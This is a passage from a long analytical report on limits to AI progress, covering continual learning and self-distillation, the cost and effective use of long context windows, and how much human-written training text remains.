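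Toner's guess lies between the two sides. She expected developers to find ways to score only a small proportion of the work people care about automatically, but she expected the resulting skills to transfer well enough that a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples could train a model in each new field. If so, experts' time would remain scarce, but each skill would require much less of it. Millidge raised the more mundane limit that AI could learn many small fields that no company has yet thought worth the compute.

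### Why one user's sessions are too little data

Patel has argued for well over a year that models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. He repeats this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), while also expecting superintelligence by 2030. The two views are compatible partly because he thinks models will soon learn from deployment, where the experience they lack already exists. By his estimate, 30 to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to running models for users, and almost none of what happens in those sessions improves the model.

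The difficulty is the amount of data. Within a session, a model can learn a fact about a company from one sentence. Training the same fact into the weights normally takes many examples. Patel illustrates the difference with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each token it reads, the model stores about 320 kilobytes in its working memory. Its weights hold 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, which it had to share among 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text:

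70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

That is 35 million times less. The figures measure storage rather than understanding, and a person also forgets most of the details of a working day. Still, the difference is so large that a developer can't simply let the working memory grow as a model gathers experience across jobs. The alternative, holding months of one job in context, depends on how well models use very long inputs.

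Companies that already train on deployment data get round the problem by pooling data from many users. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to code, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, in a similar cycle. According to O'Neill, Cursor tests the latest version on an internal benchmark every five hours and releases it only if it does better. Both models learn one kind of lesson from a huge number of people, whereas an agent that had to learn how a particular firm works would have only that firm's sessions.

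Frequent small updates also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old abilities. O'Neill said this happens after hundreds of small updates with both supervised fine-tuning and the distillation method described below. RL changes the weights much less, so it preserves more old abilities but adds little new knowledge. Millidge said a model that keeps training from the same starting point eventually stops improving, which is why companies still train new base models. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with an algorithm he and his collaborators developed, but nobody has yet shown this in a frontier model.

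Developers could also reduce the problem by releasing new models more often. The three researchers expected the interval between releases to shrink from about three months to weeks, then days and eventually hours. Lessons common to many users would then reach the weights quickly, even if one firm's peculiarities did not.

### Self-distillation, step by step

On-policy self-distillation is a way to move what a model has learned in a session into its weights. The model trains on its own attempts ("on-policy") and learns to match a teacher's predictions ("distillation"). The teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a user's explanation during a long session that the company bills its German customers in euros.

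1. The developer chooses a relevant request, such as "draft an invoice for our client in Munich".
2. The model answers without access to the session. In this role it is the student.
3. The same model, now with the session in its context, acts as the teacher. It goes through the student's answer and calculates, at each position, how probable it finds every possible next token.
4. The training program compares the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer together.

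A common measure of the difference at one position is

D = Σ p(v) log (p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the student gives "dollars" 90% and "euros" 10%, while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%, then D is about 2.4. At most other positions in the invoice the two agree and D is close to zero. Training therefore changes mainly what the session taught, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour largely alone.

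The method needs no grader and gives the model a signal at every token, whereas RL usually gives one score for the whole attempt. It also avoids training the model to memorise the session, which is the problem with the most obvious alternative, fine-tuning on the transcript. As Patel points out, nobody gets better at a job by memorising everything that happened each day.

However, the teacher can only pass on what it has learned from a session. If it drew the wrong conclusion, training would make that mistake permanent, and without a grader nothing in the procedure would catch it. The signal also becomes less useful after the student makes a serious error, because the teacher is then scoring the rest of an answer it would not have started. One proposed fix is for the teacher to rewrite the answer from the error onward.

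In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert demonstration of the task. The student learned new skills and facts more accurately than with supervised fine-tuning, and forgot much less. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the forgetting that O'Neill described after hundreds of updates. An expert demonstration is also much cleaner than an ordinary working session, in which the user may be vague or wrong.

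Later methods use information that a deployed agent would have. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a method whose teacher sees feedback from the environment, such as error messages. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), the teacher sees the user's next message, which often reveals what was wrong with the last answer. The model also keeps and revises a list of guesses about the user's preferences, so it doesn't have to learn directly from every remark. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a full cycle in which a system extracts general lessons from its work, trains them into the weights, and resumes work with the updated model.

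These methods make better use of scarce experience but don't add to it, so an agent that has seen one product launch still has only one example to learn from.

### Rehearsal in a simulated world

Patel's more speculative proposal, which he calls dreaming, is that a model could multiply its experience by practising in simulations it builds from what it has seen on the job. The precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that simulates dozens of steps for every step it takes in the real game. Patel thinks it would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. A language model might similarly spend a night writing environments that resemble one user's work and updating its weights by training in them.

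*SPADE* is a small step in this direction, since its model wrote its own environments and improved by training in them. But those were short games and simulated tools, whose rules the model could write down completely. An Atari game also gives constant feedback that corrects a player's wrong predictions, whereas a business might learn only after a year that it had misjudged its customers. If an agent rehearsed a sales negotiation hundreds of times against a simulated customer who cared more about price than the real one, it would become very good at offering discounts, and might do worse with the real customer than if it had not rehearsed.

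## Context length: what it costs and how much of it models can use

An agent that could keep its whole history on a job in context would have less need to rehearse or to move lessons into its weights. Patel presents the optimists' argument that, because people often say a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model only needs a context window that holds six months of work.

Most leading models accept about 1 million tokens of context. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 1,000 working hours, about six months, would read 15 million words, or roughly 20 million tokens. A video recording of the same hours, at a million tokens an hour, would come to a billion tokens.

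### How attention works

A transformer connects tokens to one another through a calculation called attention. In each layer of the network, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to find the relevant ones, then collects their values. The weight that token *i* puts on token *j* is

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

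where q_i · k_j is large when the query and the key match, d is the length of the lists, and the sum covers token *i* and everything before it. The weights add up to 1. When a coding agent reads a call to a function, for example, attention can put most of the weight on the line, thousands of tokens earlier, that defines the function.

In full attention, the model compares every token with itself and all earlier tokens, which takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons per layer for a text of n tokens. That is about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for 1 million. The rest of the network does the same amount of computation per token regardless of the text's length, so attention accounts for most of the computation only in very long prompts.

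The model also has to store the keys and values, because later tokens will need them. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes.

Patel's comparison of working memory with weights uses this figure of about 320 kilobytes per token. At a million tokens, the working memory would take roughly 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the weights. One copy of the weights can serve many users at once, but each user needs separate working memory, and the chips have to read all of it to produce each new token. Meta gave this model a window of only 8,000 tokens, which needs about 2.6 gigabytes.

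### Cheaper kinds of attention

Developers have three main ways to reduce these costs. Each one limits what the model can look up.

| Kind of attention | What each token can use | What the model gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Every earlier token | Nothing, but the cost is highest |
| Sliding window | A fixed number of the most recent tokens | Direct access to older text |
| Linear | A running summary of fixed size | Exact recall of details that the summary has lost |
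| Sparse | Earlier tokens chosen by a cheaper selection step | Anything the selection step misses |

A sliding window of 1,024 tokens reduces the comparisons needed for a 1-million-token text from 500 billion per layer to about 1 billion. Older information can still reach the latest token indirectly, because each layer can pass it along by one more window. Across 60 layers, it could travel about 61,000 tokens, probably losing detail at each step. Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* describes an open model with this window size and number of layers. Google gave some of its layers full attention, including the last one, so that the model can still access distant text directly.

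Linear attention keeps a summary of constant size and updates it at every token, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the text. Sparse attention leaves the whole text available, but the model usually has to store all the keys and values, and selecting which tokens to attend to takes additional compute.

Many open models combine these methods. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. This cuts the quadratic part of the cost to a quarter, but doubling the prompt length brings it back to where it was. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash also replace the remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention.

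### Timing the closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' designs, so Epoch AI looked for signs of them in how long the models take to respond. A model has to process the whole prompt before it produces any output, and with long prompts this takes up most of the wait for the first token. That wait should therefore grow with the square of the prompt's length if full attention accounts for much of the computation, and linearly if it doesn't.

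Epoch AI sent four models prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, made up mostly of public-domain books, and told them to answer with the single word "OK". It turned reasoning off, shuffled the order of the lengths, and put a new 16-digit number near the start of each prompt so that the provider could not reuse its work on an earlier one. It then fitted the curve

T = α + βx + γx²,

where T is the time in seconds, x is the prompt length in millions of tokens, and γ measures the curvature.

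| Model | Requests | α | β | γ | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 0.65 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.59 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | 0.47 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 1.80 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

For Terra, the quadratic term exceeds the linear term above about 690,000 tokens. Adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt delays Terra's response by 0.07 seconds if the prompt is 100,000 tokens long and by 0.22 seconds if it is 1 million. For Sonnet, the delay is 0.13 seconds at either length. Two other statistical methods, based on the assumption that queues and routing can only slow a response, gave curves of the same shape.

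The evidence is much weaker for Opus than for Sonnet. A straight line fits Opus's times well, but they varied so much that the interval for its curvature also includes Terra's value. Latency is also only indirect evidence of a model's design, since a provider could flatten the curve by using more chips for longer prompts.

Claude's time to start answering grows almost linearly with context length, but this does not yet make it faster. At 850,000 tokens, the fitted times are about 11 seconds for both Terra and Sonnet, 18 for Sol and 20 for Opus. If the curves continued to 10 million tokens, Sonnet would take just over two minutes and Opus just under four, compared with 14 for Terra and 19 for Sol.

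Epoch AI calls this extrapolation a stress test rather than a forecast, because it has no measurements beyond 900,000 tokens. Epoch also assumed that the Claude models scale exactly linearly, but a curvature too small to detect today would become important at that length. If Sonnet's γ were 1.3, at the top of its interval, the quadratic term alone would add 130 seconds and double the wait.

OpenAI may also be changing its approach. GPT-6 Astra still had strong curvature, with a γ of 11.6, but γ fell from 11.7 for GPT-6 Sol to 4.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol took one second longer than GPT-6 Sol to respond to a prompt of 50,000 tokens, but two seconds less for one of 850,000.

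### Why long sessions are expensive

OpenAI charges twice the normal input price and 1.5 times the normal output price for GPT-5.6 requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic charges the same price per token regardless of request length. When Anthropic adopted that policy in March 2026, Willison noted that Google also charged more for long requests, starting at 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

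Even at a flat price per token, the total cost of a session grows with the square of its length, because the agent rereads its whole context at every step and each reread is billed. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, for a total of 1 million. It rereads about 250 million tokens. Providers offer a large discount for text they have already processed. Anthropic charges $0.50 per million such tokens for Opus 5, so the rereading costs about $125, compared with about $6 to process the million tokens the first time.

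If the agent instead cleared its context every 125 steps and carried over a summary of 10,000 tokens, rereading would cost about $33. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does something similar. The GPT-5.6 models accept 1.05 million tokens, but by default Codex summarises its history before the history reaches 272,000. Epoch AI reports that senior OpenAI staff have publicly advised users not to raise that limit.

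### Windows stopped growing

Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025, with a 90% interval of 10- to 50-fold. At that rate, a window of 1 million tokens in mid-2024 would have grown to 900 million tokens by mid-2026.

Context windows at the frontier did not grow like this. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already accepted 1 million tokens in February 2024, and later 2 million. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a window of 1.05 million tokens, with input limited to 922,000. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, a profile of the Google model released in September 2026, lists a window of 1 million, and EconoTimes reports the same size for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic spent this period catching up with Google, which did not extend its lead.

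The amount a model can write did grow. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* gives a limit of 64,000 output tokens. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* that the limit for Gemini 4 Argon is about 1 million, though the prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer all share the same window.

### How much of the window a model can use

A model's effective context, the longest input it can still use accurately, can be far shorter than its context window. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated effective context as the input length at which a model would score 80%, averaged over two tests. In one test the model answers questions about a long story, and in the other it finds one of two similar passages in a conversation.

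Llama 4 Scout had the longest window in the data, at 10 million tokens, but it fell below 80% at about 460 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window of 2 million tokens, stayed above 80% up to about 6,900, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a window of 1 million, did so up to 877,000. The longest effective contexts grew more than 250-fold in nine months, much faster than windows did.

These lengths are rough estimates. The story test stops at 192,000 tokens, so the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an extrapolation. Epoch AI also fitted a straight line to each model's scores, but accuracy doesn't always fall so smoothly. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 made no mistakes on the story test up to 8,000 tokens, dipped at 16,000 and 60,000, and collapsed at 192,000.

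Effective context also depends heavily on the task. On the same kind of question, but with eight similar passages in the conversation instead of two, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only up to 8,000 tokens. That is less than a hundredth of its estimated effective context.

The eight-passage version, MRCR v2 8-needle, has become the standard test. A long conversation might include eight requests for a short story about a lighthouse, each answered with a different story, and the model has to reproduce the fifth. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 97% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 86% at 64,000 to 128,000, 58% at 256,000 to 512,000, and 37% beyond that.

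The next table shows scores at or near 1 million tokens, roughly in order of release. The last two scores come from OpenAI, the scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from the software company CodingFleet (2026), and the rest come from the March survey.

| Model | Score near 1 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% |
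| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because testers use different settings. For example, the survey found three scores for GPT-5.2 at lengths up to 256,000 tokens, ranging from 63.9% to 77.0%. But the increase from below 20% to 96% in little more than a year is far too large to be explained by different settings, and the models' context windows barely changed. Progress was uneven, since Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as the model it replaced.

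Simpler tests make models look better at using long context than they are. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises retrieval above 99% for Gemini's window of 1 million tokens, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% on the harder test. The advertised figure can still be true, because finding one distinctive fact is much easier than telling eight similar passages apart, as the harder test requires.

Harder tests still leave room for improvement. Graphwalks fills the context with a list of links between points that the model must trace. In one version, the model has to find every point that links directly to a given one. In another, called BFS, it has to follow links outward over several steps. According to the reference site Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the first version at 1 million tokens. On BFS, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million. GPT-5.5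 had scored only 45.4 on BFS at 1 million tokens a few months earlier, so this ability is improving quickly too.

### Why accuracy falls with length

Part of the problem is the arithmetic of attention. The weights add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens take weight from relevant ones. Suppose the match for the one relevant token scores 10 and the match for every other token scores 0. Its weight among n others is

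e^10 / (e^10 + n),

which is 96% when n is 1,000 and only 2% when n is 1 million. To restore the weight to 96%, its score would have to rise from 10 to about 17. A model has many layers, and can combine them to find a token more sharply than this, but it has to learn to do so. Similar passages are a harder problem, because their scores are all high. If eight stories match equally well, each gets an eighth of the weight, however short the text is.

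Training on short contexts, which Amodei mentioned, may be another cause. A model trained only on texts of up to 200,000 tokens has never had to connect two tokens 800,000 apart.

Developers have a strong reason to train on shorter texts. If they cut a fixed amount of training text into pieces of length L, the total number of comparisons in full attention is proportional to L. Increasing the length from 8,000 tokens to 1 million would therefore require 125 times as much computation for attention. Suitable material is also scarce. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, longer than almost any novel, and in most long documents a reader can predict the next sentence without remembering the first chapter. Developers can join unrelated documents to make longer texts, but the earlier documents don't help the model predict the later ones.

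Reinforcement learning can supply long sequences in which early events matter, since an agent that forgets an instruction fails the task. But a model has to generate its tokens one after another, so long attempts are slow. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes less than two minutes and an attempt of 1 million takes almost three hours, not counting the time spent running tools. With a key-value cache as large as Llama 3 70B's, running 64 of the million-token attempts at once would take about 20 terabytes of memory by the end, and GRPO would still give each attempt only one score.

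The model has to learn both how to do the task and how to use a long context from the same score. If an agent fails because it overlooked a message 600,000 tokens back, the score doesn't show which message it missed. Developers can give the model more targeted practice with artificial exercises such as the eight lighthouse stories, where a program can identify exactly which passage the model should have found. Scores on such exercises may then rise faster than the model's ability to use a long, messy working history.

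### Summaries and notes

Most agents get round the context window's limits by compaction, in which the model summarises its history and continues from the summary. This can extend a session indefinitely, but each summary loses some detail. OpenAI gives the example of a summary that omits why a fix failed, so the agent might try it again. The losses add up when each summary is based on the previous one. If a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten.

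With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative in Codex. The agent keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, so it doesn't have to compress them again each time. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that it never wrote down. OpenAI launched the feature as experimental and planned to make it the default within weeks.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to work out by acting, provides the clearest measurement of what an agent gains by keeping its state. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's default scaffold, at a cost of $26,000. In a scaffold that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long histories, it scored 99.9% for $19,000, presumably because it did not have to work out the same things again. The second scaffold changed two things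 at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from compaction.

Models also differ in how well they use notes. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8 play the deck-building card game *Slay the Spire* with and without files for saving notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Anthropic's announcement gives only this ratio, so the size of each model's gain is unknown.

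Patel doubts that notes can replace learning. He compares relying on them to a saxophone lesson in which a beginner plays for a while, writes down what went wrong, and hands the instrument and the notes to another beginner. Notes work well for passing on facts, such as the currency a client pays in, but poorly for skills the writer can't put into words. However, a strong model already has most of the general skills a job requires, so much of what it has to learn on the job may be facts.

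### Sub-agents and search

An agent can also divide a job among sub-agents, each with its own context, and read only their reports. Ten sub-agents that each process 100,000 tokens need a tenth as many attention comparisons in total as one agent that processes 1 million. The main agent's context also excludes the material that the sub-agents read and rejected.

BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, gives a rough idea of the benefit. According to figures reproduced by the site jc-aiwiki, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, and Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5%. Teams may also do better because they use more compute and try more routes to the answer, and these scores don't separate that from the benefit of extra context. Web research is also unusually easy to divide. By contrast, if two sub-agents edit different parts of the same program, one may break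 an assumption the other relies on, and neither will report it.

Search lets an agent work with far more text than any window holds. The payments company Stripe reported, according to The Decoder, that Fable 5 took one day to complete a migration in a codebase of 50 million lines, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. At around 10 tokens a line, the codebase contains about 500 million tokens, enough to fill a one-million-token window 500 times. The model didn't need to hold it all in context, because a programmer can search for every use of an old function and change the files one by one.

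Search fails when the agent does not know what to look for, such as when it has completely forgotten a requirement. Full attention avoids this problem because it covers every earlier token without the model first having to decide to search.

### Does context limit long tasks?

METR's central estimate of the time horizon rose from about two hours for GPT-5 to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, and later models went beyond what its tasks could measure. Meanwhile, the leading context windows stayed at about 1 million tokens. The time horizon could not have grown this way if agents had already been using the whole window and long tasks needed window length and other abilities in fixed proportions.

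Some recent tasks are also much too long to fit in a context window. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would produce nearly 11 million tokens in that time. Formal proofs suit work that exceeds the window, because once the computer has accepted a lemma, the agent can use it without remembering how it was proved.

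OpenAI's settings for Codex are further evidence that the size of the window is not the main constraint. Programmers can give GPT-5.6 almost four times the default context, but OpenAI advises against it. The default and the advice partly reflect the price of long context, though. If a million tokens cost as little to reread as 200,000, and models used them just as accurately, OpenAI might well choose a higher default.

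Effective context could still be a bottleneck, because it did grow. Scores near 1 million tokens on the test with eight passages rose from under 20% to 96% over roughly the period in which time horizons lengthened. Better recall may have caused some of the increase in time horizons, or better training in general may have improved both. If recall was the cause, developers have now used up most of the gain available within existing windows, and further gains would require longer windows or better reasoning across them. If agents improved mainly by making fewer mistakes and keeping better notes, their progress need not slow when windows stay the same length.

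A developer could separate the two by giving the same agent the same long tasks with context limits of 100,000, 300,000 and 1 million tokens, and seeing where success stops improving. The tasks would have to depend on a long history, unlike METR's self-contained ones. In many long self-contained tasks, each step needs only the result of the previous one, which a repository stores in its files.

Context probably matters more in ordinary office work, as the forgotten constraints and missed messages in *OSWorld 2.0* suggest. Jobs that last months are harder because the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. Suppose a supplier explains a late delivery in March, then contradicts that explanation in August. An employee who remembers both conversations may notice the contradiction, but an agent that works from summaries will notice only if it recorded the March explanation,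 which it had no reason to doubt at the time.

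## Text and human annotation: how much is left and how much better it can get

An agent starts every job with what it learned in pretraining, mostly from text that people wrote for one another. The supply of this text grows much more slowly than developers' computing power, so forecasters have long expected a shortage of it.

### Counting the text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate of how much public text exists, and revised it heavily in 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, the plain text on an average page at 7,000 bytes, and a token at about 4 bytes:

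250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

All of these figures are uncertain. Combining their full ranges gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion.

Much of this text is useless for training. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, recalls that one widely used collection shrank from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes when its makers removed repeated passages, cookie notices and placeholders. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use 10 to 40% of web text without hurting performance, and that training on it several times is equivalent to having 3 to 5 times as much. Keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion distinct tokens, and four useful passes over those give an "effective stock" of about 400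 trillion. The 2024 summary by Villalobos and colleagues gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The largest published training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-trillion-token set would grow to 400 trillion in a little over four years. At 3.7-fold a year, another estimate from Epoch AI, it would take less than three.

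Starting from compute leads to a similar date. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so C = 6ND for a model with N weights and D tokens. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a training run makes the best use of its compute with about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they tested it on. Substituting N = D/20 gives

D = √(20C/6).

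For GPT-4, which took an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, this comes to 13 trillion tokens. Using up 400 trillion tokens would take 5 × 10^28 operations, a thousand times as many. Villalobos and colleagues expected training runs to reach that size in about 2028, and gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when models would use the whole stock.

Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. With compute unchanged, multiplying the tokens per weight by k multiplies the text needed by √k. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per weight. That is about ten times the recommended ratio, so the model used roughly three times as much text as the best-performing model trained with the same compute. If every developer exceeded the ratio fivefold, text would be projected to run out earlier, in 2027,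 and if they exceeded it a hundredfold, in 2025.

### The forecasts against the record

The original 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024 was wrong. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens, half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated collections, which made the estimated stock five times larger. Researchers also found that repeating text during training does little harm, which increased the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5.

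The 2024 forecast is harder to check, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets. Several developers of open models do. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens. In 2026, DeepSeek reported more than 32 trillion for its V4 models, and The Decoder gives 33 trillion for the larger one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a collection of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them written by models.

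From Llama 3 to DeepSeek's V4, the largest of these published sets grew 2.2-fold in about two years, while the trend behind the forecast implied nearly sixfold growth. If published sets keep growing about 1.5-fold a year, they won't reach 400 trillion tokens until about 2032. Developers of the leading closed models may well train on much more text, so this estimate is weak evidence of when they will run out.

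OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* cites Elon Musk's claim that AI had exhausted all human training data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that the world had reached "peak data". These remarks make more sense if they refer to good text that is easy to obtain. Between 10 and 40% of Common Crawl is 13 to 52 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's 33 trillion falls in the middle of that range. A developer who wants much more has to find pages that Common Crawl lacks, train on the same text repeatedly, or generate new text.

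Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Adding this text to the public web would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half, because demand grows exponentially. Training on private messages would also violate their senders' privacy. Paying people to write text at this scale is impractical. If 10 million people typed 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, they would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

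A developer with a fixed amount of text can still train a larger model on it. Part of a model's prediction error comes from having too few weights, and part from having seen too little text. Adding weights reduces only the first part, so the gains eventually stop. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with 300 trillion tokens, adding weights could be worth as much as a 100-fold increase in compute before it stops helping.

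### Reading the same text again

Training on the same text a few times works about as well as training on fresh text, but later passes add less and less. Developers mostly repeat their best text, such as maths. Good specialist text is harder to find than ordinary web pages, so without repetition its share of the training set would shrink as the set grew.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, measured how many times specialist text should be repeated. They took distinct specialist text equal to 2.5% to 10% of the token budget, showed it to the model one to seven times, and filled the rest of the budget with web text that the model saw once. Models predicted unseen maths text best after about five passes, and code, Wikipedia and medical text best after fewer. If distinct maths text equals 5% of the budget, five passes make maths 25% of the training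 text.

The best number of repetitions depended mainly on how predictable the text was, and hardly at all on the amount of text. Each pass helps a model learn more facts, but also makes it memorise incidental details of wording. When text is hard to predict, the harm from memorising outweighs the benefit after fewer passes.

Li and colleagues found that larger models tolerate slightly more repetition than small ones when the amount of training text increases in proportion to model size, as it usually does in practice. Earlier studies had concluded that larger models tolerate less, but they trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text. A developer can therefore find a safe number of repetitions in a cheap trial on a small model and use it in a full-size run, at least if this trend continues at much larger scales.

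### Better data or better models?

Filtering and repetition get more out of the same text, so some of AI's past progress must have come from better use of data. Researchers usually call any reduction in the compute needed for a given score "algorithmic progress", whether it comes from a better network design or from better text.

Published estimates of this progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, even though their designs are not very different. Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that data explains much of this gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, chosen to teach the tasks they want models to do well.

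In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published an experiment that directly compared progress from model recipes with progress from training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe and one public text collection. A recipe includes the network design, the method for adjusting the weights and the training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on a far larger crawl, and its makers trained a classifier to select pages likely to improve a model's results.

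They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the best balance between weights and tokens. They compared the models on ten benchmarks, all fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, and converted the scores into compute multipliers. Comparing how well the models predict text would have been unfair, because a model does best on text like its own training set.

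| What changes from its 2019 to its 2025 version | Compute multiplier at 10^19 operations | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15, from the yearly gain | 1.57 |

Better data therefore saved about three times as much compute as better models. The combined multiplier was about 15, much lower than the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and his co-author consider the gains mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the collection explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But that analysis used a single budget and one training run per combination, and the compute savings clearly overlap.

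### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment's largest compute budget is 10^19 operations, and GPT-4 took an estimated 5 million times as much. At the Chinchilla ratio, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million weights on 6 billion tokens, less text than even OpenWebText contains. The experiment therefore shows the value of better text but almost none of the benefit of the newer collections' larger size.

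Data quality may matter less at that scale. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one may learn something useful from almost anything. A frontier developer that filtered as strictly would also have too little text left and would have to repeat it dozens of times. *K2-Horizon* offers some evidence that quality matters less for large models. The K2 Team chose its data mixture by predicting benchmark scores for full-size training runs, instead of relying on scores from small trials, and the resulting mixture was largely web text.

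The comparison could also make some recipes look less efficient than they are. The experimenters carefully tuned only the peak learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, and some recipes may have needed different values for other settings. One later recipe, GPT-NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget, which the experimenters say may be due to noise in the benchmarks.

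"Better" data here partly means data that resembles the test. The Pile, a later collection, includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code. Models trained on it did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText on benchmarks with questions in English prose. The collections might have ranked differently on coding benchmarks.

The experiments on these collections didn't measure the effect of synthetic text or of material bought from experts. Most of the collections are selections from Common Crawl, and better selection from a finite archive can't keep producing gains forever. The experiments also miss much of what model research achieved, because many innovations keep large training runs stable or fit them into memory, and a run of 10^19 operations is too small to need them.

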